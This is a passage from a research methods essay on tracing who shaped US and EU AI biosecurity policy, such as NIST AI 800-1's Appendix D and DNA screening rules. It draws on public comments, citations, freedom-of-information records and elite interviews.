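The RFI also led a commenter to copy from NIST. In September, the centre defined biological AI models as AI systems that include biological information, data and outputs. In October, NIST published a 20-word definition of chemical and biological models, based on what the models can help scientists analyse, predict or generate. By March 2025, the centre was defining biological AI models in the same words as NIST, leaving out only "novel chemical or".

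If NIST put the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's March version into the final guidance, a search limited to comments on the second draft would make the centre look like the author. Only the removal of the word "novel" would be good evidence of the centre's influence. The centre had asked NIST to delete that word in its *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) because it is hard to determine when a design is new.

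### Whose work Appendix D cites

Endnotes are another source of evidence, because they name documents that the drafters knew about. Appendix D has 25, numbered 56 to 80:

| Source | Number of notes |
|---|---|
| US government documents, including NIST's own model tests | 14 |
| RAND, NTI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank | 5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 |
| A biology benchmark and a blog | 2 |

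None of the notes cites Johns Hopkins, the Frontier Model Forum or EBRC. Officials may have used these organizations' comments without citing them, and they may have added some citations after writing the text. But a citation does show that officials had come across the work, which the matches with the comments cannot show.

The best-documented link between a stakeholder and a specific suggestion involves NTI. In Appendix D, NIST suggests that AI developers could help DNA sellers by attaching cryptographically signed certificates to a model's designs, recording where each design came from and what the user intended to do with it. The idea is unusual, it was not in the July draft, and NIST cites a 2024 NTI report by Carter and colleagues for it. The report is a more likely source than any of the comments discussed above, though NIST might have heard of such certificates elsewhere and cited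 the report for convenience. NIST could have used the report without NTI sending a comment.

Companies may also have had more effect through their publications than through the forum's reply. NIST cites Anthropic's safety policy when it recommends that developers consider forecasting how much a model could improve as people build better tools around it. It cites an OpenAI study when it suggests matching a model's abilities to the steps an attacker must take. Both companies belong to the forum, but a researcher should credit these ideas to the cited documents unless there is evidence that the forum's reply brought them to NIST's attention.

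### Who claims credit

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, also say that NIST's revisions reflected their feedback. They may be right. NIST's list of main updates includes changes for developers of open models, which anyone can download and which are the AI Alliance's central concern.

However, "reflected" could mean only that the new text agrees with what a group wanted. More than 70 experts contributed, and several may have wanted the same thing. Johns Hopkins was more cautious than either group. It thanked the drafters for including several points but did not say that it was responsible for them.

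In the table, "weak" means the text fits the request but another explanation is at least as good. "Moderate" means a document also links the stakeholder to the wording. No request has strong evidence of influence, which would require something like an internal email or a draft with margin comments.

| Request or idea | Result in the second draft | Main rival explanation | Strength of attribution |
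|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins: apply the guidance to large biological AI models | Not granted, and Appendix D excludes them | None needed | None |
| Johns Hopkins: add a section on biological AI models | New appendix, but on general models | The October memorandum and a wider plan that included cyberattacks | Weak |
| Johns Hopkins: put pandemic-level risks first | More emphasis, but no firm priority | The Homeland Security report | Weak |
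| Johns Hopkins: cover accidents or make their exclusion clear | One sentence added and the exclusion moved | The Homeland Security report and ordinary editing | Weak |
| Johns Hopkins: use safe proxy tests | More detail and a biological example | The July draft already recommended them | None for the idea, weak for the example |
| Frontier Model Forum: do uplift studies | Detailed advice added | Published studies by OpenAI and RAND | Weak |
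| Frontier Model Forum: study general models that use specialised ones | Brief mention | The July advice on tools and NIST's own tests | Weak |
| EBRC: describe the risks of specialised design tools better | None, because the request came after the draft | None needed | None |
| NTI report: attach signed certificates to AI designs | Suggested, with a citation to the report | NIST had the idea already and needed a reference | Moderate |

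## What freedom-of-information records reveal

The public comments on NIST's drafts gave no strong evidence of influence, because published documents rarely show how officials worked on a text. Emails and internal drafts can show this, but a freedom-of-information (FOI) request is often the only way to get them, and governments may withhold the most useful pages.

### Records that bear on authorship

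A draft with tracked changes is usually the best record. Suppose NIST released the working file of Appendix D, and it showed an official adding the advice about signed certificates with the margin comment "from the NTI report". That would show where the idea came from, which is unclear from NIST's published citation. But the name beside a change is that of the person who typed it, who may have been following a manager's instructions.

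An email in which a stakeholder proposes wording is good evidence of influence if the wording later appears in the policy. The researcher learns who received the proposal and when, and can look for the phrase in drafts from before and after that date. An official's note forwarding the email with "let's use this" would make the case for influence very strong. Without drafts or a reply, the email is open to the same rival explanations as a published comment.

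A calendar entry is weak evidence of influence. If an OSTP official's calendar lists a call with DNA sellers a week before a screening threshold changed, the sellers had access. They may have asked for the new threshold or for something else, or the official may have called to announce a decision. Notes of the call would help, though they reflect what the note-taker thought worth writing down. Calendars are more useful for ruling out claims of influence, because a meeting held after officials finished a text cannot have shaped it. They also help researchers decide whose emails to request, and for which week.

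Hiring agreements show who employed an official before, who paid the salary and what the job was. They can establish that someone with ties to an organisation worked on a policy, but not that the organisation supplied any of the policy's wording.

Agencies also hold comments that they never posted, like the 146 that Tran and colleagues requested. These comments can weaken a claim of influence as easily as strengthen it. For example, a group that seemed to be the only one asking for a provision looks less important if the unposted comments include the same request from six others.

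Officials who draft with a chatbot may also leave evidence in their prompts. A request to shorten a pasted letter from a trade association, for example, would be strong evidence of influence. But Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that prompts often fall outside the legal definition of a federal record. They warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they keep no record of their interactions with AI.

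### Which American offices must answer

According to the Department of Justice, courts apply FOIA to a White House office only if it has substantial authority independent of the president. The Office of Management and Budget is covered because it prepares the federal budget, and OSTP is covered because it can evaluate and fund research. FOIA does not cover offices that only advise and assist the president, and courts have put the National Security Council, the Domestic Policy Council and the vice president's staff in that group.

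A researcher may not get all of a draft that OSTP shared with the National Security Council, even when OSTP holds a copy. The Department of Justice tells agencies to give special handling to White House records in their files. These records can raise questions of executive privilege, the president's claim to keep advice confidential.

FOIA does not apply to records held by Congress, the courts or private businesses. If a DNA seller emailed a senator's staff to oppose mandatory screening, neither side would have to release the emails. If the senator then wrote to an agency, a researcher might still obtain that letter by requesting it from the agency.

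The five-year wait for Biden's presidential records ends on 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some will stay closed longer, because a president can restrict certain categories for up to twelve years after leaving office (January 2037 for Biden). According to the National Archives' *Presidential Records*, one of these categories is confidential advice between a president and advisers, which could include many drafts of Executive Order 14110. The same five-year wait applies to the current administration, according to the Trump Presidential Library's *Submit a FOIA Request*, so its records should open in January 2034 if the president serves the full term.

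### What agencies may withhold

FOIA has nine exemptions. Four of them matter most for this kind of research:

| Exemption | What it covers | A biosecurity record it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | An intelligence assessment of who could make a pathogen |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Security data that companies gave the government under a confidentiality law |
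| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | A DNA seller's customer list |
| 5 | Internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications | A draft screening policy with officials' comments |

According to the Department of Justice, an agency can withhold a record under an exemption only if it expects disclosure to harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The agency must also consider releasing part of the record, which is why many released pages are mostly redacted.

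Exemption 5 is the main obstacle to tracing influence. It is meant to let officials argue frankly before they decide, and agencies can use it to withhold a record for 25 years after creating it. However, it covers only memos and letters within or between agencies. In *Klamath* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that it did not protect papers that Native American tribes had sent the Interior Department to advance their own claims to water. An email from a trade association asking for a policy change is usually not protected either, although the agency may black out business secrets.

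Freedom-of-information records often include a stakeholder's request but not the officials' discussion of it, which researchers need to judge whether the policy would have been different without the request. A lobbyist may look influential because their email is the only readable page in the file.

Advice from an agency's outside consultants is harder to obtain, because courts often treat them as part of the agency. NIH could argue that Bryce Nickels's comments on the gain-of-function drafts were internal because Nickels was a contractor. Its argument would be weaker if another geneticist had sent the same comments uninvited.

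### British and European law

In the United Kingdom, section 35 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information about the formulation or development of government policy. The exemption can cover letters from outsiders as well as internal memos. But a department must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Secrecy is usually harder to justify once the government has announced its policy, so a request for drafts of the October 2024 screening guidance has a better chance of succeeding now than in summer 2024. The department could still argue that it is developing the next version.

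British central government departments can also refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which is 24 hours of staff time at the set rate of £25 an hour. The limit covers time spent finding and extracting the information, but not time spent deciding what to black out. A request for every email about gene synthesis could easily exceed it, whereas a request for two officials' emails about a single threshold probably would not.

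Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens, residents and companies registered in the EU can request documents from the European Parliament, Council and Commission, including letters from lobbyists. While a decision is pending, an institution may refuse if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making and no overriding public interest requires release. After the decision, this exception covers only opinions written for internal use.

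A researcher studying the Biotech Act could also ask for the tables that negotiators use in closed talks between the three institutions. The tables show each institution's wording side by side, so the researcher can see where a phrase came in. In *De Capitani* (2018), the EU's General Court rejected the Parliament's argument that it could presume such tables confidential. A lobbyist's email to an individual member is much harder to get. Under the Parliament's rules, papers that members write count as Parliament documents only after the members formally submit them.

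### OpenAI's paper on the EU AI Act

The best-documented example of an AI company's private requests comes from the EU. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used FOI requests to obtain the Commission's records of its dealings with OpenAI.

In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. According to the official record, they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk. The record mentions no proposed wording, and a Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper with specific requests. A researcher with only the meeting record would know what worried OpenAI but have no request to compare with the law.

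Perrigo made the comparison in June 2023 using the European Parliament's version, which was still subject to negotiation. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gives a similar result:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The adopted Act | Did OpenAI get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their output could pass for human work | No such category, but providers must mark AI-generated content | Yes |
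| Do not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | Separate duties for general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful | Yes, but with new duties |
| Exempt uses in education and employment that only assist a person | Exempts several kinds of minor or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people | Mostly |
| Allow quick safety updates without a long new assessment | New assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider had planned for the change | Partly at most |

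Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." That fairly describes the first row, but it describes only preference attainment. The company sent its paper to Commission and Council officials, whereas the amendment disappeared from the Parliament's text. To establish influence, a researcher would need to know whether the paper, or its arguments, reached the members who dropped the amendment.

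Other explanations are plausible. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, so OpenAI's paper may have added little to the pressure. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the paper and the Parliament's vote, and gave lawmakers a new reason to write separate rules for such systems. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views, which makes it more likely that someone read the paper, but the officials who asked may already have had doubts about the draft.

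The exemption for assistive uses is the most promising to investigate. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". National governments were revising their own version of the Act throughout 2022. If one of their drafts from before September contained a similar exemption, then OpenAI's paper did not introduce the idea. If the exemption first appeared a few weeks after the paper, the case for influence would be much stronger.

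According to one released record, OpenAI told Commission officials in March 2023 that developers could adjust an AI's instructions so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. The adopted Act's preamble lists chemical and biological risks among the dangers of the most powerful models. But in the part of the record that Perrigo quotes, OpenAI was describing its product and did not ask for any wording about these risks.

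### Hiring records of a White House adviser

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) relies mainly on hiring records. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET, held senior White House jobs from March 2021 to June 2022. Documents released under FOIA show that he brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

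The article connects this arrangement to Anthropic through a chain of funding. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Most of the foundation's money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI companies were using arrangements like Buchanan's to influence policy "from the inside".

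The records show who hired Buchanan, under which law, and how he was paid. The reimbursements mean that taxpayers, not CSET's donors, ultimately covered his salary. The article reports no draft or email showing that CSET, its donors or Anthropic supplied policy wording. Anthropic's letter came in 2025, after the Biden administration had imposed the chip controls, so it cannot have caused them. None of the reported documents concerns the wording of a biological provision.

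Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that they had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. Buchanan added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledges that the ties do not prove that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

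To link CSET to the biological section of Executive Order 14110, a researcher would need a draft of that section and evidence that some of its wording came from CSET.

### The refusal to release the AI testing framework

An FOI request can fail almost completely, even when the requester sues. In the summer of 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. It did not publish the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework includes any biological tests. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent agencies its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for it.

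Protect Democracy sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had sent 132 pages that revealed very little. The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of records. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

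Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. They did supply a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record with a description and the reason for keeping it secret:

| Withheld record | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
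|---|---|---|
| The framework, 7 pages | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, 7 pages | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about partners cleared for early access, 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even an index like this gives a researcher some evidence. It shows that officials had a draft at least nine days before President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, and it mentions a discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that White House staff went over the completed framework with companies on 4 August, four days after the date on the document. Those meetings cannot have shaped that version, though earlier ones could have.

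For its messages to the companies, the government cited national security, a cybersecurity law and business confidentiality rather than Exemption 5. It said the list of partners came from the companies' confidential customer lists. Requests for records about a DNA screening policy could meet similar objections, because such a policy also depends on information about customers. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government had applied the exemptions properly.

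Even a full release might have revealed little about influence, because Protect Democracy mainly wanted to know what the framework required and who had joined it. It did not ask for companies' suggestions or earlier drafts. The government's refusal is not evidence for or against any company having shaped the text.

### Who is missing from released records

FOI records make some channels of influence much more visible than others. Agencies leave more evidence than the president's advisers or Congress, and emails leave more than phone calls. A release may refer throughout to a scientist who sent NIST three pages of suggestions, but it will not mention an executive who made the same points over dinner with a presidential adviser. A researcher studying OpenAI's briefings on biological risk, for example, could request the agencies' slides and notes but not those of the president's staff, and so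 could easily conclude that the agencies mattered most.

Text messages are also easy to lose. In 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* messages between the Commission's president and the head of Pfizer about vaccine purchases. The court found that the Commission had not credibly explained why it did not have the messages, but the newspaper still did not obtain them.

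Public records laws also expose some academics more than others. Every American state has such a law, and these laws generally apply to state universities such as the University of Washington. A researcher could ask that university for emails between its Institute for Protein Design and federal officials about the 2024 commitments on protein design. Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and MIT are private, as are the AI companies and DNA sellers. The University of Washington's protein designers might therefore look unusually active only because their employer had to release its records.

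Delays also limit what these records reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Organisations that can afford to sue may get answers sooner, so the records that reach the public partly reflect what those organisations wanted to know.

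### Wording a request around one provision

A FOIA request must reasonably describe the records, and an agency does not have to answer questions or write new explanations. "Who influenced Appendix D?" would therefore fail. A request about the advice on signed certificates could read:

> Please provide emails, attachments and drafts dated 1 July 2024 to 31 January 2025, from the files of the staff who drafted Appendix D of NIST AI 800-1, that discuss attaching cryptographically signed certificates to biological designs. Include correspondence with people outside the government. Please provide drafts as original word-processor files, with tracked changes and comments.

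The request covers the months from the last draft without the advice to the first draft with it. It asks for the original files because a PDF can lose the record of who changed what. It leaves out NTI's name because a search for "NTI" would find only records that mention NTI, and the researcher would not learn if somebody else had suggested certificates first.

It also helps to ask how the agency searched. Protect Democracy requested the search terms, the places searched and the names of the people whose files officials checked. Without those details, a requester can't easily tell whether a reply of "no records" means that the record doesn't exist or that the agency looked only for "certificate" when its staff wrote "signature". Protect Democracy also asked for a Vaughn index at the start, but agencies generally do not have to supply one unless the requester sues.

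Narrow requests are especially important at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which has two full-time FOIA staff and received 239 requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026). Its backlog grew by 91 requests, to about 120% of the number it received that year. OSTP attributes this partly to requests that cover 20 or more employees or span at least two years. Simple requests took about seven days on average, but fewer than one in ten of the requests it processed qualified as simple.

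A request about NSTM-6 could stay within those limits, because the White House issued the policy 18 months after President Trump ordered the revision. A researcher could ask for emails and drafts about the 50-nucleotide threshold from three or four officials. The Office of Science and Technology Policy does not open attachments, so the request should go in the body of the email.

The OpenAI, Buchanan and testing-framework releases include no drafts or emails about DNA screening or AI biosecurity guidance. Someone else may already have requested such records. OSTP does not publish a log of the requests it receives, but anyone can obtain that information through FOIA, and requesting it first would be sensible.

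## What interviews with officials and lobbyists reveal

Some influences on policy are never written down, so freedom-of-information requests can't retrieve them. In July 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence. An agency may hold the invitation and the slides. But if someone brought up DNA screening over lunch and an official later changed a draft as a result, only the people involved would know.

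Interviews can also reveal which options officials discarded early, who drafted the text, and why the drafter chose a particular phrase. For example, a drafter could quickly say whether NIST had ever planned to cover protein-design models in Appendix D. Comparing comments with published drafts could not reveal this.

Easier access to records may even have made interviews more necessary. *Interview Research in Political Science* (Mosley 2013) reports an argument by the Congress scholars Beckmann and Hall that legislators and their aides moved more of their work behind the scenes once journalists and the public could easily look up legislators' formal actions. Officials who know that anyone can request their emails have a similar reason to phone instead.

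### Whom to interview

Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argued that researchers who trace a decision should choose their interviewees deliberately, because some people know far more about what happened than others. Random selection suits pollsters, who want to know what a large population thinks. If twelve people worked on a provision and a researcher picked four of them at random, there would be a two-in-three chance of missing the person who wrote it.

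The first step is to list everyone who helped shape the provision, using released emails, calendars, comment letters and the contact details on official notices. Each interviewee can then suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. People tend to recommend colleagues they get on with, so a researcher who starts with one biosecurity specialist may end up with ten who all give the same account. It is safer to start separately in each agency and stakeholder group, and continue until nobody mentions a new name.

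The list should cover every role. For the exemption of computational research in the July 2026 life-sciences policy, it might look like this:

| Role | What the person may know | What could distort the account |
|---|---|---|
| Junior official who typed the sentence | Earlier wording and who sent changes | May not know why a superior wanted them |
| Senior official who approved it | Why the exemption went in | Wants to appear independent |
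| Government lawyer | Whether a legal problem forced the wording | Has to keep legal advice confidential |
| Outside reviewer of a draft | What that draft contained | Saw only some versions |
| Protein designer who wanted the exemption | What designers asked for, and whom they asked | Wants credit |
| Biosecurity specialist who opposed it | What officials said when they refused | May blame a powerful opponent |

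Well-known people are the easiest to find and often the most willing to talk, but they may not have seen the sentence being traced. Two former Biden officials spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer under their own names: David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine who had worked on pandemic response, and Paul Friedrichs, a retired general who had led the White House pandemic office. Both are obvious people to ask about biosecurity in general, but a little-known staff member who kept the master copy of the 2024 screening framework might be a better witness to its wording.

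People who lost the argument are worth interviewing because they remember proposals that left no trace in the final text. They also have no victory to take credit for, though they may prefer to blame their loss on money rather than on a better argument. According to Mosley, one large study of American lobbying interviewed groups on every side of each issue. Three interviews were enough for many issues with two sides, but one issue took fifteen. A biosecurity provision that several agencies, companies and universities care about would probably need more than three.

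### Questions about words and dates

"How much influence did you have?" is a poor question, because it asks the interviewee to do the researcher's job. Interviewers often learn more by asking what happened on a particular occasion than by asking why things happen, a point Mosley credits partly to Beckmann and Hall. About the 50-nucleotide threshold in NSTM-6, a researcher could ask an official:

- What number was in the first draft you saw, and when did you see it?
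- Which other numbers did people consider?
- Who first suggested 50 to you, and was it in a meeting, a call or an email?
- What did you change afterwards?
- Is there a draft, email or calendar entry that would confirm the date?

The last question is the most valuable because the answer can narrow a records request. If the official remembers a call with a DNA supplier in the second week of March, the researcher can request two weeks of one person's emails instead of every message about gene synthesis. A draft that disproves the official's memory would also be useful.

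It is better to establish the order of events before asking why a phrase was chosen. The researcher does need to ask why, since the documents often lack the reason, but someone who has just explained that the threshold followed from the science may then describe the meetings in a way that fits. Widner's chapter in *The Case for Case Studies* lists question order among the things that affect an interview's reliability, along with how interviewers present themselves and how close the interview is to an election or other sensitive event.

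The wording of questions also matters. When Mosley interviewed professional investors, the term "government partisanship" meant very little to most of them, but they understood "left-leaning government". The word "influence" may cause a different problem with officials, because it can sound like an accusation. An official who would deny that a DNA supplier influenced the threshold might readily say that the supplier was very helpful in setting it.

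### Errors in testimony, and ways to check them

Lobbyists have reasons to claim credit. The political scientist Jeffrey Berry warned in 2002 that interviewees have no obligation to be objective or to tell the truth. He suggested asking them to criticise their own case. A researcher could ask a trade association which of its requests failed, who else made the ones that succeeded, and what the best argument on the other side was. If the association cannot name any failures, its account of its successes deserves less trust. The researcher can then compare the date of the meeting that supposedly changed the text with the dates of the drafts.

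Officials have the opposite incentive, to deny outside influence. Dür quotes a complaint from a survey of interest-group research about decision makers' "equally vociferous claims of freedom from any outside influence". Denial is less likely if interviewers ask where a number in the text came from instead of who influenced it, or if they ask the junior staff who handled the text. But officials can also exaggerate an outsider's role. Christensen, who studies the influence of experts on policy, mentions the concern that politicians use experts as cover for decisions already made. An official might credit a famous virologist with a restriction that was in the draft before the two spoke, because that sounds better than saying a superior wanted it.

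A statement that makes the speaker look bad is usually more credible than one that makes the speaker look good. If a lobbyist says that the group's letter arrived too late to matter, or an official says that a paragraph came straight from a company's email, neither has much reason to invent it.

Honest people also misremember. Dür describes how they let what they know now colour their memory of what they knew then, and how they arrange unconnected events into a story. American screening policy is easy to misremember because the government ordered, issued, revised, suspended and replaced it within about three years. An official who has become used to the 50-nucleotide figure may remember it as the goal from the start. Interviewers can check for this by asking for the person's unaided recollection first, then showing the dated drafts and noting what changes. If they show the drafts first, the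 official can simply repeat what the drafts say.

Several interviewees may also be repeating one source. Suppose three officials say that a DNA supplier proposed the threshold. If two of them learned this from the third, the researcher has only one witness, who may be mistaken. The researcher should ask everyone how they know, and count only those who heard or read the proposal themselves. Dür points out that outside experts may similarly be repeating what they have read in academic studies. A new study that interviews them will then seem to confirm the old ones.

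Confidentiality makes it harder to check interviewees' accounts against each other. As Mosley explains, an interviewer who has promised confidentiality generally cannot tell one person what another has said. The interviewer can say that accounts of a meeting differ, but in a group of four, even that may identify a source. Public drafts avoid this problem because the researcher can show them to anyone.

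#### Anonymous witnesses and missing ones

Anonymity encourages interviewees to talk but prevents readers from judging what they say. Tuncel (2025), in *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, examined 145 articles based on elite interviews that 13 leading journals published between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 70% concealed interviewees' names, which is often reasonable. But about 26% did not give the number of interviews, 71% did not explain how they recruited interviewees, and 82% did not list interviewees, even by job. Only 10% reported the questions. If an article on DNA screening left out the same details, readers could not tell whether three accounts of a company's influence came from three agencies or from three employees of a rival.

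A researcher can describe an unnamed interviewee more specifically than as "an official". Mosley suggests, for example, "senior finance ministry official". When the interviewee makes a claim about wording, it also helps to say whether they saw the drafts and attended the meeting.

Refusals to be interviewed can distort a study as much as lies. If biosecurity specialists agree to talk and an AI company forbids its staff to, the researcher will learn in detail what the specialists did and almost nothing about the company. The specialists will probably look more influential than they were, although they may also attribute a great deal to the company. In Brussels, as Dür notes, the easiest people to interview are often Commission officials, who may have a stake in how events are described.

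People also refuse interviews because of who is asking. Mosley mentions that Woliver, a scholar of abortion politics, had more trouble interviewing pro-life activists than pro-choice ones because many assumed Woliver disagreed with them. Company staff may be just as wary of an academic who has written about corporate capture. An introduction from a former colleague might help, and former employees may be freer to talk, though some have signed agreements that prevent it. Without interviews, the researcher has to rely on the company's letters and on emails held by agencies.

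Tuncel argues that articles should report whom the researcher could not interview, because this is informative too. Reporting that eleven of fourteen specialists and one of nine company staff agreed to be interviewed, for example, would greatly help readers interpret the findings. A refusal is not evidence that the company got its way, since companies also refuse interviews about their failures.

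### How researchers collect attributed influence

In 1999 Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren described a method for studying attributed influence, the influence that people say a stakeholder had. The researcher asks key players about their own influence, asks other key players about that influence, and then assesses both sets of claims against further evidence. They call the method EAR, for ego perception, alter perception (alter is Latin for "other") and researcher's analysis.

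Suppose a DNA supplier says it persuaded the government to set a threshold of 50 nucleotides, and two officials and a rival supplier agree. The researcher then obtains a draft that already contains the number and predates the supplier's first contact with the drafters. In this case, the draft should outweigh all four accounts. Without it, the researcher would have had little evidence beyond the agreement of the officials and the rival, who may have been relying on the supplier's own press release. The method's reliability therefore depends on the evidence available for its last step, in which the researcher checks the claims independently.

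A survey can cover every channel of influence at once. Dür notes that people who judge a group's influence will probably consider its public campaigns and economic weight as well as its direct lobbying. They may also know about a private dinner that left no record. But respondents may not know enough about other groups to judge them, or they may answer strategically, for example by inflating an opponent's influence to provoke a backlash.

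Survey answers are often too general to explain a provision. If influence were scored from 0 to 10 on each of ten provisions, a company that dictated one threshold and had no other effect would average 1, the same as a university group that had a slight effect on all ten. The average would not show where the threshold came from. According to Dür, people also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and experts may base their overall judgement of a group on one prominent case.

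A group's reputation for influence can differ from its effect on a policy text. OpenAI is well known in Washington, and the belief that big companies are powerful is the kind of widely accepted view that Dür warns expert surveys can reinforce. Few people outside NIST would name NTI when asked who shaped AI 800-1, but NIST cited an NTI report for its advice on signed certificates. A survey might easily be wrong to rank OpenAI above NTI on that provision. Reputation can also have real effects, since officials may soften a rule if they expect a powerful company to fight it. Even then, a high survey score would not show which rule they had softened.

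### What interview studies have found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The interviews covered what capture would look like, which companies and trade bodies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily.

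The experts most often said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. They said companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, and supply the default standards and ways of measuring risk. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying legislators, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies direct research agendas or promote particular researchers. Nine described companies managing the information that policymakers receive. Seven said that policymakers defer to the industry's status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

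These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel, not how often it worked. Fifteen experts could all have had the same well-known episode in mind. About twice as many experts mentioned agenda-setting as media influence, but this does not show that agenda-setting has twice the effect. Because the study was about capture, the experts were answering questions about how industry succeeds in influencing policy and had less occasion to discuss when it fails.

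Still, the study suggests that if companies influence policy mostly by supplying the default way to measure a risk, a researcher who searches for their wording in the final months of drafting will be too late. It would make more sense to ask NIST's drafters where they first came across uplift studies and who persuaded them that these were the right test.

The interviews also predate the second Trump administration. Wei and colleagues published their study in October 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force. The administration began by removing barriers to AI development, but in spring 2026, after new models proved able to hack into computer networks, officials embraced the kind of oversight they had once rejected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Experts interviewed today might give a different account of what companies want and whether they are getting it.

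Later researchers have mostly turned to other evidence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* categorizes the industry's methods of influence. Tran and colleagues, who found that businesses cited relatively little evidence in public comments, add that industry has an enormous advantage in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. The nine experts who described companies managing information may have been thinking of lobbying rather than comments.

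The most relevant evidence on officials' own views comes from outside AI. In 2024 Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne published a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency. Tran and colleagues report that these regulators valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. If biosecurity officials think the same way, a protein designer who sends test results is more likely to influence them than a company that sends a statement of principles.

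However, the survey measured what regulators value, which may differ from what changed their rules. Regulators are supposed to decide on the evidence, so few would say that they paid more attention to whoever had the best lawyers. The respondents were also recalling work at an agency that normally had to publish its proposals and answer comments. The people who wrote NSTM-6 do not appear to have had a public docket, so data may have reached them only from people they already knew.

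None of these studies asked the drafters of an AI biosecurity provision how they arrived at its wording. The closest published testimony comes from journalists' interviews, including some about Executive Order 14110.

### Few witnesses, and fewer each year

By the end of President Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer. The team shrank rapidly after President Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in at various times included a junior fellow without a security clearance, two CIA staff with little expertise in the field, an Air Force doctor and the part-timer from RAND.

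A researcher studying the 2024 screening framework can approach a fairly large group of former White House staff. For the July 2026 research policy and NSTM-6, that group may be tiny, although staff at agencies such as NIH and NIST would know some of what happened. If only two people handled a provision at the White House and both refuse to be interviewed, the researcher may have nobody else to ask.

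Turnover also means that different interviewees saw different parts of the drafting. The government took 18 months to replace the screening framework, and someone who left after six months cannot explain a change made in the last week. Asking every interviewee when they started and stopped working on the text, and marking those dates on a timeline beside the known drafts, would show which changes no interviewee saw, however confidently they explain them. Interviewees also differ in access. The fellow without a clearance could not have attended a classified discussion, so "I never heard a company ask for that" would mean less coming from the fellow than from someone who had been in every meeting.

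Departures also change who is willing to speak. The three former officials who described the team's size asked for anonymity because they feared professional retaliation. A current White House official, replying to the newspaper by email, defended the administration's work but did not address questions about the staffing changes. Researchers, too, are likely to get candid but critical accounts from former staff and approved statements from current staff.

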